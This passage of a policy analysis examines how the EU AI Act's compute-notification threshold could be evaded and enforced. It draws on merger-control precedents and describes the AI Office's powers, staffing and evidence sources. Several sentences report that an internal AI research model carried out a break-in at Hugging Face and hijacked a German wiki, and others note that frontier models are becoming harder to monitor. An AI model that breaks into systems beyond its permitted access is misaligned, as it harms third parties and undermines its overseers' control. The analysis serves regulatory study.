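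A compute total has the advantage of staying the same, so an inspector who obtains the training logs two years later can check the number that the developer should have reported. A past user count may be harder to check because the company may have deleted the underlying visitor data for privacy reasons.

In the platform cases, Opera could challenge the decision on Edge because the Commission had announced it, and the General Court examined Opera's arguments even though the decision was addressed to Microsoft. If the Commission accepted an AI developer's rebuttal without announcing it, a rival that had complied with the systemic-risk duties would not know there was a decision to challenge.

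## Merger control: filing thresholds and penalties for not filing

Companies planning a large merger can't close the deal until competition authorities have had time to examine it, whereas a platform that meets a threshold can carry on as before while the European Commission decides how to respond. Merger control has relied on companies to report their own deals since the 1970s in the United States and since 1990 in the EU, so it offers a much longer record than platform regulation of how companies behave around a filing threshold.

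American companies used to complete mergers before the government reviewed them. Stapp (2019) notes in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the government's challenge to El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. After that long, merged businesses are hard to separate. Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large deals and wait before completing them.

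### How companies decide whether to file

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) sets the EU's filing thresholds by the companies' turnover, wherever the companies are based. The US thresholds mainly use the value of the deal. In both places, the companies check for themselves whether they meet the thresholds.

| Test | Companies must file if |
|---|---|
| EU, main test | Their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU |
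| EU, alternative test | Their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €2.5 billion, at least two of them each have more than €100 million in the EU, and they also pass turnover tests in at least three member states |
| US, medium-sized deals | The deal is worth more than $133.9 million, one side has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million, and the other has at least $267.8 million |
| US, large deals | The deal is worth more than $535.5 million, whatever the size of the companies |

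The EU figures appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711* and Legalblog.ie's *Mergers & Concentrations*. Neither EU test applies if every company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Arvola and Rosenblad's *Should you expect the unexpected?* confirms that the EU thresholds have not changed in 2026. The US figures have applied since 17 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*.

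The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, must adjust its merger filing thresholds every year in line with the size of the economy, whereas the AI Act's compute threshold has no automatic adjustment.

Turnover comes from accounts that auditors have usually checked before anyone proposes a merger. The value of a US deal is easier to influence because the buyer and seller negotiate it.

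In the US, the companies report the deal to the FTC and the Justice Department, as Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* explains. For most deals they then wait 30 days, and the authorities can extend this by demanding more documents. In the EU, the ban on closing (the standstill obligation) lasts until the Commission clears the deal. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and, if it has serious doubts, another 90 for a full investigation, with extensions in some cases. If it misses a deadline, the law treats the deal as cleared.

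A deal completed in breach of the EU ban on early closing is not legally secure until the Commission approves it. Sellers, shareholders and banks therefore have their own reasons to insist on a filing. An AI developer can train a model without anyone else having to rely on the notification, so no partner has a similar reason to insist on one.

Much of the work takes place before the formal review period starts. In the EU, companies normally send the Commission a draft and answer questions about it, which can take weeks for a simple deal and many months for a difficult one. This alerts them to possible problems early and reduces the risk that the Commission will reject the filing as incomplete. In the US, FTC staff answer informal questions about whether a deal is reportable. A similar service could help an AI developer unsure whether to count the compute used to generate a discarded batch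 of synthetic data, and the AI Office's compliance dialogues might provide one.

### Failing to file, closing early and giving false information

Merger law distinguishes three breaches: failing to notify a deal, carrying it out before clearance (gun-jumping in the narrow sense), and filing on time but misleading the authority. EU law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for either of the first two and up to 1% for the third.

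| Company | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | Misleading information | €110 million |
| Altice, 2018 | Failing to notify in time and closing early | €124.5 million, later cut to about €115 million |
| Canon, 2019 | Failing to notify in time and closing early | €28 million |
| Illumina, 2023 | Closing early | €432 million, later withdrawn |
| XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, 2025 (US) | Taking control before closing | $5.6 million |

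The telecoms group Altice notified its purchase of PT Portugal, and the Commission cleared it in April 2015. But the purchase agreement had already given Altice a veto over some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and Altice had used its influence before clearance, for example by giving instructions on a marketing campaign. The Commission decided that this amounted to carrying out the deal too early, partly before Altice had notified it, and imposed two equal fines. The EU courts upheld the findings but reduced the fine for late notification.

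Canon broke the same rules with a more complex deal. Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment business before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left no time for merger reviews. An interim buyer took 95% of the shares for €800, while Canon paid €5.28 billion for the other 5% and an option on the rest. Canon exercised the option after the authorities had approved the deal. The Commission had found no competition problem, but it treated the two steps as a single merger that Canon had begun before approval.

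Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test developer Grail in August 2021 while the Commission was still investigating the deal. According to the Commission, Illumina had weighed the likely fine against the fee it would owe Grail if the deal collapsed, and chose to close. The Commission fined Illumina €432 million, the legal maximum. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, and the Commission withdrew the fine.

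When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it notified the European Commission and waited for clearance before completing the deal. It told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that automatic matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. It fined Facebook for the false statement, even though the statement had not affected its decision to clear the deal.

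The US penalty concerned a $1.4 billion oil deal. Winston & Strawn's *FTC Imposes Record $5.6 Million Civil Penalty to Settle Gun-Jumping Charges* (2025) explains that gun-jumping includes a buyer taking operational control before closing. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *US FTC slaps fine on oil producers for gun-jumping deal*, EP Energy let Verdun and its sister company XCL take over significant parts of its daily business almost as soon as they signed the deal in July 2021. The $5.6 million penalty was a US record, but it was only 0.4% of the deal's value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025) reports that XCL and Verdun paid half of it and EP paid the rest. A few months earlier, Legends Hospitality had settled a similar case for $3.5 million.

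The AI Act has counterparts to failing to notify and to giving false information, but not to closing a deal early. Facebook's case is the most useful precedent for AI because it concerned what the company was technically able to do. A developer that argues its model should be left out of the systemic-risk category makes a similar claim about what its model can do, often as a forecast. The Commission caught Facebook because a public change to the product contradicted the company's statement. A developer's low forecast might be harder to expose, since the developer could attribute a better result to unexpected success in later training.

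### How companies behave near the threshold

In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the US threshold from about $10 million to $50 million, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. A change in the general business climate should affect both kinds similarly, but an authority is far more likely to object to a merger between competitors.

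Notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group, but there was no such rise among the larger deals. Wollmann concluded that the old duty to file had deterred companies from attempting some mergers.

Stapp accepts that the change increased mergers but not that it harmed competition. Wollmann classed two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, and these codes often cover areas many times larger than a real market. Some of the additional mergers may have been beneficial. The US authorities blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 afterwards, which is too few to establish an effect on outright prohibitions.

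Wollmann's later paper, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism because it covers kidney dialysis, where patients use nearby clinics and markets are therefore easier to identify. It studies about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them exempt from filing. When a reportable purchase would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%. Wollmann estimates that requiring a filing for every dialysis deal would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the authorities $10 million, not counting the companies' own costs.

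The study of medicines by Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023) supports the same conclusion. Net prices rose by an average of 60% after deals below the disclosure threshold, but only slightly after larger ones.

These studies concern companies that did not have to file. Other companies appear to have adjusted their deals to avoid having to file. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the US threshold. According to their 2021 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they used deals from 2001 to 2019 to rule out other explanations. The cluster moved each year with the FTC's threshold. It did not appear at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt.

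The contracts suggest how the companies did it. Deals in the cluster more often included earn-outs, payments that depend on how the acquired business performs later, which give the buyer more discretion over how it values the deal. Buyers also paid less up front and compensated the sellers in other ways, such as by keeping the chief executive.

Companies also had a reason to keep quiet about deals below the threshold. Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can draw the authorities' attention to it. Among more than 123,000 US mergers between 1994 and 2011, about 60% had no published price. After 2001, the number of deals without a published price rose by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from companies' annual accounts. For example, if a company spent $60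 million on two acquisitions in a year and announced a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the unpublished prices fell between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have needed a filing under the old rules.

AI developers near 10^25 FLOP have similar options. A developer can plan a training run that ends at 9 × 10^24, or lower its total by using a teacher model whose training doesn't count. It can also stop publishing the parameter and token counts that let outsiders estimate the total. Several leading developers have done this, though probably for competitive reasons. Researchers could look for clustering below the compute threshold, as Kepler and colleagues did for deals, but they would need accurate totals for many more models than developers now disclose.

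A filing threshold can also miss deals because it measures the wrong thing. For some US deals, the duty to file depends on the book value of the acquired assets, and accounting rules leave most intangible assets, such as know-how developed in-house, out of that value. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) finds that thousands of purchases of companies rich in such assets have gone unreported as a result. Training compute thresholds have a comparable gap, because a model distilled from a larger one can use less training compute than its capabilities suggest.

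### Reaching deals below the threshold

US authorities can challenge a merger of any size, because the filing rules determine only whether companies must report it. The dialysis study suggests that this power achieves little without a filing. When Senator Philip Hart introduced the original bill in 1975, he warned that the authorities depended on the press to learn about mergers. The European Commission's power to designate an AI model has the same weakness when the developer doesn't notify it.

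Authorities can ask companies about deals they did not report. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest US technology companies to list the unreported acquisitions they had made over the previous decade. The order is a precedent for asking AI developers about models that fell below the compute threshold.

The EU has less freedom than the US, because the Commission can generally review only mergers that meet its turnover tests. Grail had no sales in the EU. But Article 22 of the merger regulation lets member states refer deals to the Commission, and from 2021 the Commission encouraged them to refer deals they could not review under their own laws. France referred the Grail deal, and several other countries joined.

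The Court of Justice rejected this practice on 3 September 2024, holding that a country with its own merger rules cannot refer a deal that falls outside them to the Commission. The court stressed that companies need to be able to tell easily whether they must notify, which is the purpose of thresholds. The Commission withdrew its guidance, and McDermott's *Q2 2026 EU and UK M&A news* (2026) describes the Commission's route to smaller deals as narrower and more predictable.

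Several countries have since given the Commission another way to review deals below the filing thresholds. According to Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II*, authorities in nine member states can now "call in" a deal below their national thresholds if they suspect a problem. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up with negligible revenues, and referred it to the Commission. The Commission cleared the deal unconditionally in December 2024, but Nvidia sued anyway. According to the official case notice on EUR-Lex, Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in power is loosely defined and discretionary, and that using it this way breaches the Illumina ruling. The General Court heard the case in March 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet.

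Authorities also have narrower tools for deals that revenue thresholds miss. Chambers' *Small Fish, Tight Net* recounts that Germany added a test based on deal price in 2017, after Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp escaped review because WhatsApp earned so little in Germany. In November 2025, Germany ordered the waste company Remondis to notify all its future mergers in that industry, whatever their size. Weil also reports that France fined the medical booking service Doctolib €50,000 for a 2018 merger it did not have to notify, treating the deal as an abuse of a dominant position. The fine was small because the law was unclear at the time.

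Designation under the AI Act resembles a call-in, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the numerical threshold. Its legal basis is stronger than that of the Grail referral, since the Act itself gives the Commission the power and lists the criteria. But if the Commission tried to fine a company for not notifying a highly capable model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the company could use the reasoning in Illumina to argue that it had no easy way to tell that it had to notify. The ruling concerns a different law and applies only by analogy, but it supports the Commission's narrow reading of the notification duty.

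Merger authorities also face time pressure. In 2026 the Commission declined to take over a review of Vanderlande's purchase of Siemens Logistics because the companies had completed most of the deal more than a year earlier. The AI Act sets no comparable time limit on the AI Office for designating a model.

### Should AI models wait for clearance?

A clear threshold lets most developers work out whether they must notify without a lawyer, but the merger evidence suggests that some will arrange their affairs to stay below it. The EU merger regulation limits this by treating closely connected transactions as one merger, and Canon's structure failed on this principle. The Commission could do the same for AI by adding the compute used to train a teacher model to the compute used to train its student when a developer trained both as parts of one plan.

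The larger difference is that merging companies must wait for clearance, whereas under the AI Act a developer can release its model the day after notifying the Commission. Larkfield, the invented developer, notified on 15 May and released its model on 7 September, seven weeks before the Commission ruled on its arguments. On the EU merger timetable, an initial review would have ended in late June without delaying the release. A full investigation would have lasted until late October and delayed it by about seven weeks.

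*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, discusses going further by requiring a licence to deploy the most capable models. This is stricter than merger control because the developer cannot deploy without approval, whereas a merger can go ahead if the authority runs out of time. A system modelled on merger control would put more pressure on the regulator and less on the developer.

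The best argument for a waiting period is that some acts are hard to undo, which is what persuaded Congress to require one for mergers in 1976. The argument is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall the copies. Waiting achieves less for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the Commission can order the company to withdraw it.

A waiting period before release also requires a test for the regulator to apply. Merger authorities assess whether a deal would significantly harm competition, and they have decades of cases to guide them. The AI Act's notification procedure concerns only whether a model belongs in a category, and a developer can accept that it does and still release the model. To clear a release, the Commission would need a standard for when a model is safe enough, and neither the Act nor current testing methods provide one that both the Commission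 and developers would accept. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) raises this kind of doubt in examining whether regulators have the technical and institutional means to run licensing schemes.

Delaying an AI release does more harm than delaying most mergers. A model held back for six months may no longer be competitive, and large companies could absorb such a delay more easily than small ones. The AI Office would also have to hire many more specialists to keep reviews from backing up. A ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. To cover that risk, the waiting period would have to come before training or internal use, when a regulator would have even less to examine.

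A short waiting period for open releases only would avoid much of this. Developers would notify as they do now, but a developer planning to publish a model's parameters would have to wait 25 working days after sending its test results. During that time the Commission could ask questions or use its existing powers to demand changes. Larkfield could have met such a rule without moving its release date if it had finished testing by the end of July.

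## How the AI Office can check what it is told

The AI Act has no waiting period like the one in merger control, where the authority can hold up a deal until it has the information it wants. Under procedural rules from July 2026, the European Commission can urgently keep a model off the market, but only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act. To check whether these conditions are met and whether developers' reports are accurate, the AI Office can use investigative powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and invite the developer to talks that the Act calls a structured dialogue. All three work best on models the Office already knows about, and a notification duty is hardest to enforce when the Office has never heard of the model.

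### Requests for information

The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the current wording of its power to demand information. The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the provider has to keep, or for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

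For a model that nobody reported, the most useful thing the AI Office can ask about is training compute, which most providers must already record. "Additional information" also seems broad enough to include the logs and invoices behind the figure, because these help show whether the developer should have notified. A developer that had not reported a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to disclose it or give a false answer. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's other rules, so lying would be a second infringement.

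The answer still comes from the developer. The Commission can enter a company's premises and copy its records in merger cases and under the Digital Services Act, but Articles 91 and 92 give it no such power. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview developers' staff during investigations. This would help, since an engineer's account might contradict a written answer. The Office also has to know whom to ask and what to ask about, because an answer about released models would not reveal an internal one.

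The scientific panel can also prompt a request, but its rules make this laborious. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the member in charge of a task needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members). The AI Office can still refuse if it foresees a risk to confidential data. A formal alert that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category needs a simple majority (31 members). Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative, but for an unreported model they would have to persuade 30 colleagues using mostly public evidence.

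### Evaluating a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to assess a developer's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from a model in the systemic-risk category. The compliance ground fits an unreported model better, because under the other ground the developer could dispute whether the model is in the category. On the compliance ground, the Office would have to request information and find the answer inadequate before it could test the model.

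Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can also ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can set minimum speeds so that a developer can't frustrate the tests with a slow connection. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, since a developer might use the logs to work out what the Commission suspects and prepare its answers.

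The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert it thinks unsuitable.

An evaluation could show that an unreported model matches the most advanced ones, which would support designating it, but not how much compute went into training. An inspector could count the parameters in the weights, but the Commission's short formula also needs the number of training tokens, which can't be read off the finished weights. The Office would therefore still need the training records. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, has about 72 billion parameters, so it would have passed 10^25 FLOP if Alibaba had trained it on more than about 23 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 18 trillion tokens.

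A request for access also has to concern a particular model, so it would not normally reveal other models. Employee-level access might, if it let evaluators see what else the staff were using, but the developer could refuse, arguing that the Act does not yet cover a model it has never put on the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

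### Structured dialogue

The AI Office may invite a developer to a structured dialogue before it requests information or access to a model. Before an evaluation, the talks can cover the developer's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The Office can also hold talks before it orders a developer to change something. Christoph notes that the Commission can then make the developer's promises legally binding, much as it does in competition cases.

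Dialogue suits a developer that has made an honest mistake. A company that discovers it left private synthetic data out of its compute total could explain the error and file late without waiting for a formal question.

Talks work poorly against a developer that is hiding a model. The developer chooses what to say, and Article 101 penalises false answers to formal requests but does not mention false statements in a dialogue. If the Office has doubts after a meeting, it should ask the same questions in a formal written request.

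### Who would do the checking

Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, and that over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would evaluate models at 36 people. Days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models.

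The figure of 140 covers the whole Office, which also promotes AI innovation. The figures of 36 and "over 40" almost certainly describe the same safety unit. They may differ because people left or because one counts posts instead of people, but neither source gives a reason. If the safety unit has 36, the compliance unit has about 35.

Politis also reports that the Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. The 38 additional people in Fortune's article would probably fill these same posts, though the article reads as if they would start at once. The two units would then have about 110 people, about 50 fewer than the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200.

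The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU's safety unit, which is most fairly compared with those 90, has fewer than half as many people. But the British institute has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research and testing.

Transformer attributes the AI Office's staffing gap to low pay, a rule that it can hire only EU citizens, and recruitment that takes months. The Office's recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in the autumn of 2025. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who, according to the Commission,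 works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

The staff shortage matters less for notifications than for other duties. A few people could ask every known developer for its compute figures and read the replies. But evaluating a single model with employee-level access would take a skilled team weeks, and the Office could probably do this for only a few models at a time.

### The first four months of enforcement

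The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia on 24 August 2026, as Borak (2026) reported two days later in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On 1 September, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gave the number only as "dozens".

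Reports differ on who received which questions. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reported that the 30 or more companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. Other reports mention more than 30 recipients and both subjects, but don't specify which companies were asked about which. Both versions could be true if most of the companies received only the copyright questions.

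Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies that had no informal contact with the Office. This makes it doubtful that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. According to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission would not say whether they were.

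By October both companies had received formal requests too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She had listed nearly the same subjects in August, so it is unclear when the two companies received their questions. Uuk records that by late November the Commission had asked both for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

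None of the questions described in public concerns training compute or whether a developer should have notified, though the Office may have asked about compute privately. Mätzler reports that the Office put its extra questions about Article 55 to providers of models with systemic risk. A developer that had wrongly left itself out of that category would have received only the general questions, unless the Office already suspected this. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results.

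The Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92. The closest equivalent so far is testing by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, after discussions with the Commission. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) also reports that ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA was testing the two newer models that month.

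This access seems to have been voluntary. However, IAPP reported that months earlier a Commission spokesperson had said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary once its enforcement powers began in August. The timing suggests that the new powers strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, though Anthropic had already offered ENISA access by June. The access was incomplete, since ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. ENISA was testing two well-known models for cybersecurity risks, which does not help the AI Office learn about models it doesn't know exist.

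The AI Office could learn more through embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines this as giving qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on it in January 2027. Open questions include whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and logs of internal use, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings.

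An evaluator who spent months inside a company would have a good chance of noticing a large unreported training run. But the Office is considering such placements for models with systemic risk, so evaluators would mostly go to developers that already accept that classification. They might find a second, undisclosed model there, but they would not find a company's only large model if the company had never notified the Office of it.

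### Evidence from outside the developer

*Recital 113* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions the AI Office's own "monitoring activities" as another way to find such models, besides the scientific panel's alerts. It does not specify what the Office should monitor, but cloud records, public estimates, test results and reports from insiders are the obvious candidates.

Cloud invoices record how many chips a customer rented and for how long. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 2.8 million hours at full speed to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer that rented fewer chip-hours than that on such chips cannot have crossed the threshold. At 20% utilisation, the bottom of the normal range for language models, reaching it would take about 14 million chip-hours. A single training run that used more than that almost certainly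 crossed the threshold. Between these two figures, the Office would also need to know the utilisation, which the invoice doesn't show. An invoice may also combine training with failed experiments and with running the model for customers, so the Office would need the developer's logs to separate them.

The Office can't easily get these records from the cloud company, because Article 91 covers requests to the provider of the model. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach. The Office could still ask the developer for its invoices, which would be better evidence than the developer's own summary because the cloud company issued them and has its own copies. Google trains in its own data centres, so it would have no such invoices.

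Records of chip purchases are weaker evidence, because they show only what a company could have trained. Even 1,000 chips of the same speed could perform 10^25 operations in about eight months at 50% utilisation. Chip records would therefore rule out only quite small developers.

The Office could compare the notifications it has received with free published estimates, such as Epoch AI's list of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Epoch's entire estimated range for a released model is above the threshold and the Office has no notification for it, there are only a few legitimate explanations. The developer might not offer the model in the EU, might have notified an earlier version from the same pre-training run, or might still be within the grace period for older models. If the range includes the threshold, the estimate is only a reason to ask the developer.

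Benchmark results are less useful for this purpose, because a model can score well without passing 10^25 FLOP, and under the Commission's reading its developer then does not have to notify. Good results would help more with designation.

People inside the company, or working closely with it, can report facts that outsiders can't estimate. The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from citizens and businesses, for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and for firms that build on a provider's model. A firm building on a model might notice that the model's documentation suggests it is far larger than the developer has acknowledged. If its complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm before closing them without a fine. An employee of the developer may have seen the compute logs, or know of a model that the company uses only in-house.

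EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, but an engineer dismissed in San Francisco or Hangzhou would normally have to rely on local law. Few employees are likely to take that risk over a compute total slightly above a threshold. They are more likely to come forward about conduct that alarms them, as the OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki did. Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk, but in a small team, where few people would have seen the figure, the company might still guess who reported it.

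The table sets out how far each source could expose a missing notification.

| Evidence | Released model far above the threshold | Released model near the threshold | Model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | Strong | Often inconclusive | Could indicate a large run, but not what it produced |
| Chip purchases | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Published estimates | Strong | Only a reason to ask | Usually none |
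| Benchmark results | Suggestive | Weak | None |
| Staff and other insiders | Strong | Strong if they have seen the compute records | Often the only source |

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with a model at 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, had released it in September without notifying. Even a careful outside estimate, with a margin of a factor of three, would run from about 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which spans the 10^25 threshold. Larkfield's cloud invoices would show roughly 6 million chip-hours, which is also in the uncertain range, and its benchmark results would look like those of a mid-ranking model. The Office could get the answer from the logs in an afternoon, and could demand them under Article 91, but something would first have to prompt the request. That could be a tip from an engineer who had seen the May training plan, or a routine question about compute sent to every known provider.

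## What failing to notify costs

If an engineer tipped off the AI Office about Larkfield's missing notification, the Commission could fine the company under Article 101 of the AI Act. Whether Larkfield had gained by staying silent would depend on the size of the fine and how likely the Office had been to find out.

### Fines under Article 101

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101 allows it to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that has, intentionally or negligently:

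- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For providers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

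Failing to notify falls under the first ground. A developer that fails to notify has probably also neglected the systemic-risk duties, which apply regardless. Article 101 does not specify whether the ceiling on fines applies to each infringement separately or to all of them together. A company that has never put a model on the market could argue that it is not a provider and that Article 101 therefore does not apply to it.

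The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds intent or negligence, so one that estimated its compute carefully but got it wrong has a defence that a developer that made no estimate would struggle to claim. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to document why they think a given model is or is not yet subject to the rules, which would help show that they took care.

In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

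Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for ignoring requests for information or refusing access to a model as for failing to notify. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, probably taken from Article 99(5). According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, that article applies the 1% figure to misleading information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems. If the lower ceiling did apply to refusals, a developer hiding a model might refuse an awkward question and risk 1% rather than answer it and risk 3%.

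### How long the Commission has

Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, in force since 10 August, set these requirements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The same rules give the Commission five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the five years start only when the conduct stops. Larkfield's deadline was 18 May 2026. If the breach happened only on that day, the Commission would have until May 2031. If the breach continues for as long as the company stays silent, which seems the more natural reading, the five years have not started. The second reading would also help the Commission fine companies for notifications due before August 2026, when its power to fine began,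 because a company still silent then would still be in breach.

A request for information, or even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape a fine by waiting.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The Commission can also require a developer to act. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

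The first of these powers does not mention Article 52, so the Commission apparently can't use it to order a developer to notify. It has little need to, because it can designate the model on its own initiative.

Withdrawal could cost far more than a fine. If a company with €20 billion of turnover earned a quarter of it in the EU, it would lose about €417 million in sales for each month off the EU market. But Article 93 allows measures only where they are "necessary and appropriate", and a late notification would rarely justify withdrawing a model. Cornelißen reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has described withdrawal and recall as options for "extreme cases". Withdrawal is a more credible threat when a hidden model also turns out to be dangerous.

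### Penalties in California and New York

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

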